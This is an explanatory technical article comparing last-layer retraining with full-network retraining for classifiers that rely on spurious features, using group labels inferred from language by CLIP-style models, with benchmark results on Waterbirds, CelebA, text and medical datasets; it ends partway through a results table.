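# Last-layer retraining versus full fine-tuning with group labels inferred from language

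## What are language-inferred groups, and what are the two ways to retrain on them?

Last-layer retraining and full-network retraining are two ways to repair a classifier that relies on a misleading pattern in its training data. A classifier here is a neural network that sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into classes. Both methods usually require labels showing which training examples follow the misleading pattern and which break it. For years, people made these labels by hand. Models that link images to text can now produce them from a short verbal description. This takes little work, but the labels are sometimes wrong, so it matters which method works better with them.

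### The Waterbirds problem

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds, the dataset that most later work on the subject reuses. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background.

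The bird is the core feature, the pattern that determines the class in every image. The background is a spurious feature: it predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the true class. A group consists of the examples that share one class label and one value of the spurious attribute, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, give their sizes:

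| Group | Training images | Validation images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 (73%) | 467 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 (4%) | 466 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 (1%) | 133 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 (22%) | 133 |

The training counts add up to 4,795, the total reported by Sagawa and colleagues, who also count 56 waterbirds on land. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists the same four sizes, but in an order that would make landbirds on water the smallest group. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups, rare in training because they break the correlation between bird and background.

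Researchers hold the validation set back from training and use it to tune their settings. In the Waterbirds validation set, unlike the training set, Sagawa and colleagues deliberately split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so it has more waterbirds on land than the training set does. They note that in a typical application the validation set would come from a random division of the training data.

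Standard training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It looks for the weights θ that make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its class label, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the network gives the right class less probability. The formula does not use the groups. A rule that used only the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) correctly, but would get every image in both minority groups wrong. Those 240 mistakes add little to an average over the whole set.

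Worst-group accuracy (WGA) does reflect them, because it is the lowest test accuracy over all the groups. Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50, a common image network, that had already been trained on the large ImageNet photo collection, and used ERM to train it on Waterbirds. It reached 97.3% average accuracy but 60.0% WGA. It classified every training image correctly in every group, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so the weakness appeared only on new photographs.

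That baseline varies with the training settings. With the same architecture, Kirichenko and colleagues measured a WGA of 74.9% for ERM, while Izmailov and colleagues measured 68.8%, so the fair baseline for any repair is the one from the same paper.

Real data can also have several spurious attributes at once, which increases the number of groups. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) gives the count as the number of classes times the number of values of each attribute. Two classes with two binary attributes make eight groups, some of which may be nearly empty.

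### The other benchmarks

Waterbirds is artificial, and four less artificial tasks will come up beside it.

CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. The class is hair colour, blond or dark, and the spurious attribute is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. ERM does even worse here than on Waterbirds, with 94.8% average accuracy and 41.1% WGA in experiments by Sagawa and colleagues.

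MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the classifier must predict whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers used words such as "never" and "nobody" in many of the contradictions, so the spurious attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation word. The smallest of the six groups has 1,521 training pairs, in which the second sentence follows from the first and contains a negation word.

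CivilComments comes from *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) and contains online comments that the classifier marks as toxic or not. The spurious attribute is the mention of a demographic identity, such as a gender, race or religion. It correlates with toxicity, but much more loosely than the background correlates with the bird type in Waterbirds. In the training counts of Izmailov and colleagues, 58% of toxic comments mention one of eight listed identities, against 38% of the rest. Izmailov and colleagues compute WGA over four groups (toxic or not, some identity or none), while Kirichenko and colleagues compute it over 16 overlapping groups, one for each pairing of a label with an identity, so WGAs from the two schemes are hardly comparable.

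The last task is to detect pneumothorax, or a collapsed lung, on X-rays. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, which appears on the X-ray as a spurious feature. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found that most of the pneumothorax images show a drain and that performance is far worse on patients without one. Those patients matter most, since a drain means that someone has already treated the condition. Unlike in the other tasks, Izmailov and colleagues know of no healthy patient with a drain in the data, so a classifier can use the drain without misclassifying healthy patients. They therefore aim for good performance on images without a drain, rather than trying to make the classifier ignore drains altogether. Because so few patients are sick, they report the area under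 the curve (AUC) instead of accuracy. AUC is the chance that a random sick patient scores higher than a random healthy one.

The benchmarks are old but still in use. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports results on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, with worst-group accuracy (WGA) as the primary measure.

### From a phrase to a group label

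Training data comes with class labels but usually lacks labels for the spurious attribute. MultiNLI is an exception because a search for four negation words is enough to label the attribute. CivilComments is more typical. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) reports that annotators rated all 1.8 million comments for toxicity, with ten people rating each comment, but labeled the identities mentioned in only 450,000 of them.

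Medical images can be even harder to label. CheXpert, another collection of chest X-rays, has no drain labels of its own, so *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) started from labels that another group had made for a subset, trained a separate network to detect drains, and ran it over all the frontal X-rays. The researchers then discarded every image whose score fell between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the validation scores, because those predictions were too uncertain. This process produced labels for only one attribute in one dataset, and it requires someone to already suspect that drains are a spurious attribute. If the spurious attribute is unknown, annotators can't be asked to label it.

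Vision-language models offer a way around both difficulties. The best known is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors (lists of numbers) in a shared space. At each training step, Radford and colleagues took a batch of N images with their N texts and adjusted both encoders to increase the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and reduce that of the N² − N mismatched pairs. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which equals 1 when they point the same way. After training, a picture of a bird among trees tends to lie closer to a phrase about a bird among trees than to one about a bird at sea.

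A language-inferred group label is one that a model assigns to an image from a verbal description, without a person having to look at the image. For example, one training image in Waterbirds shows a gull on a bamboo forest. The data already includes its class label, waterbird, but the background has to be inferred. To do this, a model computes vectors for the image and for two phrases, "a photo of a bird in the forest" and "a photo of a bird on the ocean". If the image's cosine similarity is 0.27 with the forest phrase and 0.21 with the ocean phrase, the image gets the attribute "land", which together with its class label puts it in the group of waterbirds on land. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023) labels images in essentially this way, but uses many phrasings for each background.

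CLIP matches each image to the nearest phrase even when another is almost as close, as may happen with Waterbirds backgrounds that show both land and water. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP performs poorly on satellite images and on tumours in lymph-node tissue, so it may also be unreliable for finding chest drains. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) uses a specialised relative, CXR-CLIP, for chest X-rays.

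CLIP is more useful here as a source of group labels than as a replacement for the classifier. When Kim and colleagues used CLIP to classify the birds directly, with one phrase for waterbirds and another for landbirds, they measured a WGA of 50.3% on Waterbirds, below the ERM baselines above.

Models can also help find the phrases. Kim and colleagues run a captioning model on the images that a classifier gets wrong and collect the recurring words. These include "forest" and "bamboo" for misclassified waterbirds, and "man" for misclassified blond people. Ghosh and colleagues give a large language model sentences from captions or radiology reports and prompt it to propose the attributes behind the errors. Neither approach requires anyone to suspect the background or the drain beforehand.

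### Which weights to change

Once the examples have group labels, the next choice is which part of the network to retrain. The classifier has two parts, a feature extractor and a last layer. The feature extractor consists of all the layers before the last one and turns an image into a vector of features, 2,048 of them in a ResNet-50. The last layer is linear. It computes a weighted sum of the features for each class, and the class with the highest sum is the prediction. For an image x, the network computes h(e(x)), where e is the feature extractor and h is the last layer. In a two-class problem such as Waterbirds, h has about 4,000 weights and e has more than 23 million.

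A classifier can go wrong in its feature extractor or its last layer. If some features respond to the bird and others to the water around it, but the last layer gives the water too much weight, retraining the last layer can correct the error. If the feature extractor never learned to represent the bird well, retraining the last layer won't be enough, and the feature extractor has to be retrained too.

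Last-layer retraining freezes the feature extractor and fits a new last layer. The standard version, deep feature reweighting (DFR) by Kirichenko and colleagues, fits this layer on a held-out set with equal numbers from every group. Full-network retraining updates all the weights with a loss or sampling scheme that favours the worst-performing groups. The usual example is group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which shifts weight during training toward the group with the highest loss. Either method can use language-inferred labels. Ghosh and colleagues use them to retrain only the last layer, while Kim and colleagues retrain the whole network with Group DRO.

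The choice between the two methods depends on three things. The first is whether the frozen features already contain the core feature in a form that a linear layer can use. The second is how wrong group labels affect each method, since some labels from CLIP will be wrong. The third is how much computing time and how many set-aside labelled examples each method needs.

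## How does each kind of retraining use the group labels?

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) needs group labels only on the reweighting set, the data on which it fits the new last layer, and uses them to draw a balanced sample. Group DRO needs them on every training example because it adjusts each group's weight throughout training. For both methods, researchers also use group labels on validation data to choose settings such as the strength of regularisation. This section assumes that the labels are correct.

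### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues carry out DFR in six steps:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the training set, using class labels alone.
2. Discard the last layer.
3. Run the reweighting set, normally the validation set, through the frozen feature extractor. Save the features and rescale each one to have mean zero and standard deviation one.
4. Keep every example of the smallest group, and draw a random sample of the same size from each of the other groups.
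5. Fit a logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty to this balanced sample.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 ten times with fresh random samples, and average the ten sets of weights.

In the Waterbirds validation set, the two smallest groups have 133 images each, so every balanced sample contains 4 × 133 = 532 of the 1,199 images. Within the sample, half of the waterbirds and half of the landbirds are on land, and the rest are on water. The background no longer predicts the label, so a last layer that relied on it would fit the sample poorly. In CivilComments, where one comment can belong to several groups, Kirichenko and colleagues count each comment towards the smallest group that contains it.

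Logistic regression is a standard linear classifier. Let zᵢ be the features of image i, and let yᵢ be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. Step 5 looks for the weights w and the constant b that minimise

(1/m) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·zᵢ + b))) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

over the m images in the sample. The first term is small when the score w·zᵢ + b has the right sign and is far from zero. The second term is the ℓ1 penalty. It adds a cost for the absolute size of every weight, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. The penalty matters because a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and the sample has only 532 images, so an unrestrained classifier can fit the sample with features that match the labels by chance. Without the penalty, Kirichenko and colleagues measured a WGA of 87.7% on Waterbirds instead of 92.9%, and 86.0% on CelebA instead of 88.3%.

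They tune only the penalty strength, λ. They fit the last layer on half of the validation set with each of seven strengths, pick the strength with the best WGA on the other half, and refit on the whole validation set.

Step 6 recovers some of the data that step 4 discards, because each draw picks different examples from the larger groups. On CelebA, a single draw gave a WGA of about 85%, and averaging the weights from three draws gave 88.6%. Because the classifier is linear, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the classifiers' scores.

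### Why the reweighting set should be new to the network

The benchmarks have group labels for their training sets too, so DFR could draw its balanced sample from there. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this, and also tried a variant in which the feature extractor never saw the minority groups during the ERM stage. The WGAs, in per cent, were:

| Data for the new last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
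|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation data | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Training data | 90.2 | 80.7 | 71.5 | 58.0 |
| Training data, with minority groups left out of the ERM stage | 89.9 | 89.0 | 73.0 | 66.5 |

Retraining the last layer on reused training data did worse than retraining it on validation data on every benchmark, probably because the network can memorise the few waterbirds on land in its training set. Their features then differ from those of new waterbirds on land. When Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the Waterbirds features along their two main directions of variation, the minority groups in the reused training data lay apart from the same groups in the test data, while those in the validation data overlapped with them. A last layer retrained on memorised images may therefore separate new images badly, even if it separates the memorised ones well.

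Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) developed a similar method at the same time in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* and gave a second reason. The network already has a low loss on examples it has memorised, so the gradients from those examples carry little information for the new last layer.

On Waterbirds, the validation data has another advantage: it contains 133 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set. Group size can't be the whole explanation, though, because validation data also gave a WGA 3.2 points higher on MultiNLI, even though the smallest group there has 613 pairs in the validation set and 1,521 in the training set.

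The last row of the table is consistent with this. Leaving out the minority groups should hurt performance because the feature extractor learns from less varied data, but it also keeps the minority examples new to the network until the last layer is retrained on them. Compared with ordinary reuse of the training data, WGA rose by more than eight points on CelebA and CivilComments and barely changed on Waterbirds.

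### Subsampling or weighting

DFR balances the groups by discarding examples. The alternative is to keep all n examples and multiply the loss on each by a weight that depends on its group:

(1/n) Σᵢ c(gᵢ) ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), with c(g) = 1/(G π_g)

Here gᵢ is the group of example i, G is the number of groups, and π_g is the share of the data in group g. This is inverse-frequency weighting. In the Waterbirds training set, each waterbird on land would get a weight of 4,795/(4 × 56) = 21.4 and each landbird on land a weight of 0.34, so each of the four groups would have a quarter of the total weight.

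With unlimited data, the two approaches are the same, as Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, prove in a few lines. Let L_g(θ) be the expected loss in group g. The expected weighted loss is

Σ_g π_g c(g) L_g(θ) = Σ_g π_g · 1/(G π_g) · L_g(θ) = (1/G) Σ_g L_g(θ)

Weighting each group's loss by the inverse of its share of the data cancels the group shares. Subsampling makes every group's share 1/G, where G is the number of groups, and leaves the loss unweighted, which gives the same expression. Since both approaches minimise the same function, they have the same solution.

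With limited data, subsampling and weighting can give different results. Subsampling discards examples from the larger groups, so it estimates their loss from less data. Weighting uses every example, but a few rare examples with very large weights can dominate the fit.

Experiments don't show a consistent winner. Kirichenko and colleagues compared DFR with last-layer retraining by balanced sampling, which draws from every group equally often and so has the same effect on average as weighting. Using validation data, DFR's subsampling scored 92.9% against 89.2% on Waterbirds and 88.3% against 67.7% on CelebA. They take this as evidence for subsampling. But they fitted the balanced-sampling model with ten passes of gradient descent and DFR with penalised logistic regression averaged over ten samples, so the fitting procedure may account for part of the gap.

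Nguyen and colleagues applied weighting and subsampling to the same frozen features, with 30% of the training data set aside for the last layer. Weighting gave higher WGA on Waterbirds (87.1% against 81.1%) and MultiNLI (67.0% against 64.0%). Subsampling gave higher WGA on CelebA (86.1% against 85.0%) and CivilComments (59.3% against 56.4%). The Waterbirds result makes sense because 30% of the training set includes only about 17 waterbirds on land, so subsampling would cut the set-aside data to about 68 images.

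### The best weights for a small reweighting set

Inverse-frequency weights are the natural choice when data is unlimited, but they may be too weak when it is scarce. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) work out the best weight for a simplified problem with two classes of unequal size instead of several groups. The features of each class form a Gaussian cloud with the same spread in every direction, and the two clouds are centred on opposite points. A linear classifier is trained with squared loss to separate them.

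The result depends on δ = d/n, the number of features divided by the number of retraining examples. Let π be the share of the smaller class. Inverse-frequency weighting makes each of its examples count (1 − π)/π times as much as an example of the larger class. The weight that gives both classes the same error is higher:

ρ = (1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) · δ/(2π − δ)

This weight also minimises the error of the worse class if increasing the weight on the smaller class always lowers that class's error and raises the other's, as it did in the simulations.

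Suppose there are 200 features and 1,000 examples, 200 of them in the smaller class. Then π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2. Inverse-frequency weighting gives a weight of 4, and the formula gives 4 + 3 × 0.2/0.2 = 7. With a million examples, δ would be close to zero and the two weights would be nearly equal.

The formula requires δ to be less than 2π, which means there must be fewer features than examples in a balanced subsample (400 here). Above that limit, no weight makes the two errors equal, and the best choice is to keep raising the weight on the smaller class.

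In this simplified problem, the best weighting also outperforms subsampling. A balanced subsample has the same 200 features but only 400 examples, so its δ rises from 0.2 to 0.5. If each class centre lies two standard deviations from the midpoint, the formulas give a worst-class error of 5.5% for the best weighting and 9.1% for subsampling. The gap closes as δ approaches zero, which is consistent with the proof for unlimited data.

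Applying the formula to a real network requires deciding what to count as a feature. Counting all of them gives 2,048 for a ResNet-50, more than the 1,199 Waterbirds validation images and far outside the formula's range. But most of a network's features add little information, so Stromberg and colleagues count only the directions needed to capture 99% of the variation in the features. That came to three for a CelebA task and two for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

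The CelebA task was to recognise straight hair, which appears in 21% of the images. With 20 retraining images, inverse-frequency weighting gives a weight of 3.8 and the formula gives 5.3, and the higher weight produced a much lower worst-class error. With 1,000 images, the two weights are almost identical, and neither was quite the best in the test, possibly because the validation and test images differ slightly. On CIFAR-10, with 20 images and only one or two from the rarer class, the formula again came closer to the best weight than inverse frequency.

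The researchers say that their framework covers groups as well as classes, but they derive and test only class weights. Their work is a reason to start with inverse-frequency weights when retraining on groups, and to try heavier ones when the reweighting set is small.

### Group DRO

The weights discussed so far stay fixed throughout training. They also depend on how large a group is, which is only a rough guide to how hard it is to learn. Group DRO sets its weights by the losses themselves. Sagawa and colleagues define its goal as

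min_θ max_g L_g(θ)

where L_g(θ) is now the average loss over the training examples in group g. For any weights θ of the network, the inner maximum picks out the group with the highest loss, and training tries to make that highest loss as low as possible.

Training on the worst group alone would mean switching abruptly whenever another group became the worst. An earlier algorithm did this, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They use an equivalent form of the goal:

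min_θ max_q Σ_g q_g L_g(θ)

The group weights q_g can't be negative and must add up to 1. The two forms are equivalent because the weighted sum is highest when all the weight lies on the worst group. The algorithm then alternates between two updates. It first multiplies each group's weight by a factor that grows with its loss, and rescales the weights so that they still add up to 1:

q_g ← q_g exp(η L_g) / Σₕ qₕ exp(η Lₕ)

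The step size η controls how quickly the group weights q_g change. The algorithm then takes an ordinary gradient step on all the network's parameters, with each group's gradient weighted by q_g.

As an illustration, take invented losses for the four Waterbirds groups, equal starting weights and η = 0.1. The weight of waterbirds on land is multiplied by exp(0.1 × 1.5) = 1.16, and that of landbirds on land by exp(0.1 × 0.1) = 1.01. After rescaling, the weights are:

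| Group | Loss | Start | After 1 step | After 20 steps at the same losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.1 | 0.250 | 0.237 | 0.047 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.6 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.127 |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.5 | 0.250 | 0.273 | 0.769 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.2 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.057 |

One step changes the group weights only a little, but a group whose loss stays high soon has most of the weight. In real training, the loss on waterbirds on land would fall as the network improved on them, and other groups would start to regain weight.

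Adapting the group weights during training, as Group DRO does, helped most on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues trained whole networks with Group DRO and by sampling equally from every group. Equal sampling reached a WGA of 88.0% on Waterbirds, 83.3% on CelebA and 64.8% on MultiNLI, while Group DRO reached 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7%. On MultiNLI, equal sampling did worse than even ERM, which scored 66.4% in the same experiment, apparently because it emphasized one rare group so much that the others suffered.

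For a last layer, fixed weights could in principle do as well as Group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate local minima), as it is for logistic regression on frozen features, the Group DRO solution also minimises the loss under some fixed weighting of the data. But the right weights depend on the solution, so finding them is no easier than running Group DRO. The loss of a whole network is not convex, and there may be no fixed weights that work. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points and one parameter, where Group DRO finds a compromise with a worst loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting leads to a worst loss of 1.0.

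### Why Group DRO needs strong regularisation

Group DRO can only shift weight between groups if their training losses differ. A large network trained for long enough can bring the training loss close to zero in every group. Group DRO then has almost nothing to correct, even if the network does badly on new examples from the rare groups.

Sagawa and colleagues tested two ways to stop the network from fitting its training data perfectly. One was an ℓ2 penalty, which adds a cost for the squared size of the weights. They raised it from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The other was early stopping, after one pass through the image datasets or three passes through MultiNLI. Their standard runs lasted 300 passes on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. The WGAs, in per cent, were:

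| Dataset | Method | Standard training | Strong ℓ2 penalty | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 60.0 | 21.3 | 6.7 |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 76.9 | 84.6 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | ERM | 41.1 | 37.8 | 25.0 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 41.1 | 86.7 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | ERM | 65.7 | – | 66.0 |
| MultiNLI | Group DRO | 66.4 | – | 77.7 |

With standard training, Group DRO gave no benefit on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI, though it did help on Waterbirds. Adding regularisation improved the results, but only in combination with Group DRO. When a network can't fit all the training data, ERM leaves the rare groups poorly fitted because they contribute so little to the average loss. On MultiNLI, stronger ℓ2 penalties didn't help, and only early stopping worked.

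Even a well-regularised network can be much more accurate on the rare examples it trained on than on new ones. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, Group DRO's accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data in the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant to tune. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and only 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training puts more weight on lowering the small group's loss. WGA rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

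The 91.4% figure for Waterbirds that later papers usually quote comes from a search over penalty strengths, stopping times and values of C. Such a search requires training the whole network again for each combination of penalty strength and C.

### Group DRO on the last layer alone

Group DRO is a way of weighting the loss, so it can also train a last layer on frozen features. Nguyen and colleagues do this in Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits (CROIS), which divides the training data into two parts. They train the whole network with ERM on one part, without group labels, and keep the version with the best average validation accuracy. They then freeze the feature extractor and fit the last layer with Group DRO on the other part, which needs group labels. A last layer has far fewer weights than a whole network, so it has less capacity to memorise small groups.

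They compared CROIS with Group DRO on the whole network, and also tried refitting the last layer on the same examples that had trained the feature extractor. The WGAs, in per cent, were:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO on the whole network, all training labels | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 | 70.5 |
| CROIS, group labels on a separate 30% | 89.6 | 90.6 | 77.9 | 68.6 |
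| Last-layer Group DRO on reused training data | 75.2 | 69.2 | 67.9 | 67.6 |

With 30% of the training labels, CROIS matched or beat Group DRO on three of the four datasets. It was slightly behind on CivilComments, although it reached 71.0% when half of the data was labelled. The Waterbirds lead is weaker than it looks because the comparison uses Group DRO's early-stopped result of 86.0% from Sagawa and colleagues, not their tuned 91.4%. Nguyen and colleagues used default settings for CROIS. When they added the correction for group size, CROIS reached 90.3%, close to the tuned Group DRO figure. On CelebA, CROIS beat even the tuned Group DRO result, 90.6% to 88.9%.

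The split has to leave enough rare examples for the last layer. With 10% of the Waterbirds training set, which included about six waterbirds on land, WGA dropped to 83.5%. With 5%, Nguyen and colleagues couldn't run the experiment because the sample contained no examples of one of the minority groups.

The researchers' most direct comparison of last-layer and full-network retraining uses the same labelled data and the same loss for both. They ran Group DRO on the separate 30%, once on the last layer and once on the whole network. Retraining the last layer gave higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (90.2% against 79.8%), CelebA (90.4% against 78.3%) and MultiNLI (78.0% against 75.1%), and the two tied at 69.1% on CivilComments. The whole network did worse even though the researchers searched for a good regularisation strength for it and did little tuning for the last layer. This suggests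 that full-network retraining is a poor use of a small labelled set. The comparison does not test Group DRO as people normally use it, with group labels on all of the training data.

Of the three ways to fit the last layer, group DRO also had the highest WGA on all four datasets, using the frozen features on which Nguyen and colleagues compared weighting with subsampling. Its lead was largest on the text datasets, at 11 points on MultiNLI and almost 10 on CivilComments.

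### The two methods on the benchmarks

Kirichenko and colleagues put DFR beside published results for fully tuned Group DRO. Both methods had true group labels. The table gives WGA in per cent, with average accuracy in brackets:

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 (98.1) | 91.4 (93.5) | 92.9 (94.2) |
| CelebA | 46.9 (95.3) | 88.9 (92.9) | 88.3 (91.3) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 (82.8) | 77.7 (81.4) | 74.7 (82.1) |
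| CivilComments | 55.6 (92.1) | 69.9 (88.9) | 70.1 (87.2) |

Both methods improve on ERM by 9 to 42 points but lose some average accuracy. The differences between the two methods are much smaller, with DFR ahead by 1.5 points on Waterbirds and 0.2 on CivilComments, and Group DRO ahead by 0.6 on CelebA and 3.0 on MultiNLI. DFR's standard deviation across runs was up to 1.1 points, and Sagawa and colleagues put the statistical uncertainty of their Group DRO results at 1.1 to 2.3 points. Only the MultiNLI gap is clearly larger than these uncertainties.

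That gap seems to come from how each method weights the loss, not from which layers it retrains. Nguyen and colleagues fitted a last layer with Group DRO, using half of the validation set for fitting and half for choosing settings. It reached 77.4% on MultiNLI, almost the same as Group DRO on the whole network. It also reached 90.9% on Waterbirds, 88.5% on CelebA and 70.3% on CivilComments, all within two points of DFR.

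The benchmark gives the two methods different data. DFR fits its last layer on the validation set, which Group DRO uses only for tuning. Group DRO also uses group labels for the whole training set, which DFR does not need. On Waterbirds, DFR needs 1,199 group labels, and Group DRO needs those plus another 4,795. But the Waterbirds validation set is unusually useful because it has more waterbirds on land than the training set.

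If DFR draws its balanced sample from the training set and uses the validation set only for tuning, it has the same information as Group DRO. It then trails Group DRO on all four benchmarks, by 1.2 points on Waterbirds, 8.2 on CelebA, 6.2 on MultiNLI and 11.9 on CivilComments. Much of this loss comes from reusing memorised examples. CROIS avoids this reuse by setting part of the training data aside beforehand.

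Kirichenko and colleagues also used the balanced validation data to fine-tune all the weights of a ResNet-50 pretrained only on ImageNet. It reached a WGA of 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, about four points below DFR on each. The network wasn't trained on the ordinary training sets, so the experiment doesn't show how well Group DRO would do if it trained on both the training and validation data.

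## How well has each worked with groups inferred from language?

With true group labels, last-layer retraining and full-network retraining gave similar WGA on most benchmarks. The two also look similar so far with labels inferred from language. LADDER, by Ghosh and colleagues, retrains only the last layer, while Bias-to-Text (B2T), by Kim and colleagues, retrains the whole network. Both reach a WGA of about 90% on Waterbirds and CelebA, slightly above the true-label baselines in their own papers. But the two systems differ in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't show which kind of retraining works better with inferred groups.

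### Last-layer retraining with LADDER

LADDER starts from a classifier that has already been through ERM, usually a ResNet-50. It then works in seven steps:

1. Learn a linear map from the classifier's features to CLIP's image vectors, so that the features can be compared with text.
2. For each class, average the mapped features of the validation images that the classifier gets right, and subtract the average for those it gets wrong. The difference points towards whatever the correctly classified images have and the others lack.
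3. Retrieve the sentences whose CLIP vectors best match that difference, 200 for photographs and 100 for medical images. The sentences for photographs are captions from a captioning model, BLIP. Those for medical images come from radiology reports or report templates.
4. Give the sentences to a large language model, GPT-4o, which proposes attributes that the classifier may rely on and writes five test sentences for each.
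5. Score every image against every attribute, and label the attribute as present if the score converts to a probability above 0.5.
6. For each attribute, draw a balanced sample from held-out validation data, as in DFR, and fit a new last layer to it.
7. For each test image, find the attribute with the highest score and classify the image with the last layer for that attribute.

The map in step 1 consists of a matrix W and a vector b. With e(x) for the classifier's features and v(x) for CLIP's vector of the same image, they minimise

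(1/n) Σᵢ ‖W e(xᵢ) + b − v(xᵢ)‖²

over the training images. The score in step 5 is then

s(x) = (W e(x) + b) · t

where t is the average of CLIP's vectors for the five test sentences.

On Waterbirds, the retrieved sentences for landbirds mostly describe birds on branches in bamboo forests. GPT-4o proposed five attributes from these sentences: a bamboo forest, the colour yellow, perching on a branch, perching on top of a tree, and being in flight. Only the bamboo forest directly describes the background. The prompt includes the task, classifying bird species, but omits words such as "water", "land" and "background" to avoid revealing the answer.

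To deal with the bamboo, LADDER fits a last layer to a sample balanced so that bamboo no longer predicts the class. A gull in front of bamboo should score highest for the bamboo attribute, so LADDER would classify it with that layer. But the layer may still rely on another attribute, such as whether the bird is flying, because its sample is balanced only for bamboo.

Ghosh and colleagues tested LADDER on UrbanCars, a benchmark with two spurious features, the background and a nearby object. When neither matched the class, accuracy dropped by 69.2 points for ERM and 3.8 for LADDER. It dropped by 5.8 points for Whac-A-Mole, an earlier method that requires the spurious features to be specified in advance. However, LADDER's mean accuracy was 92.2%, against 95.2% for Whac-A-Mole. If the drops are relative to mean accuracy, Whac-A-Mole was slightly more accurate on the hardest images, at 89.4% against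 LADDER's 88.4%.

LADDER gets its labels from the classifier's own features, while the simpler method described earlier runs CLIP's image encoder on each picture. LADDER can therefore label only attributes that the classifier's features represent. This should be enough for spurious attributes, since a classifier can't rely on an attribute its features don't represent.

The threshold is a less obvious choice, because a probability of 0.5 corresponds to a score of zero under the usual logistic conversion, and CLIP similarities are often positive even for a poor match. In the earlier example of the gull on bamboo, the similarity was 0.27 with the forest phrase and 0.21 with the ocean phrase. A threshold of zero would accept both, while choosing the more similar phrase would select only the forest. The labels therefore depend on how the scores are scaled and centred, which the paper's method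 section doesn't describe.

### LADDER on photographs and medical images

Ghosh and colleagues compared LADDER with DFR and Group DRO, which both used true group labels, on Waterbirds, CelebA and three medical datasets. NIH ChestX-ray14 contains 112,120 X-rays for the collapsed-lung task. RSNA-Mammo and VinDr-Mammo contain mammograms for detecting cancer or a suspicious abnormality, and the supposed spurious feature is calcification, small deposits of calcium in the breast.

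The table gives WGA in per cent. The figures in brackets are average accuracy for the photographs and mean area under the curve (AUC), multiplied by 100, for the medical images.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | DFR | LADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 (88.2) | 87.1 (88.8) | 88.2 (92.3) | 91.4 (93.1) |
| CelebA | 62.2 (94.1) | 88.1 (91.4) | 87.1 (89.3) | 88.9 (89.8) |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | 60.3 (87.4) | 71.1 (85.2) | 70.5 (86.1) | 76.2 (86.8) |
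| RSNA-Mammo | 69.8 (86.5) | 72.3 (85.1) | 71.2 (85.1) | 76.4 (85.3) |
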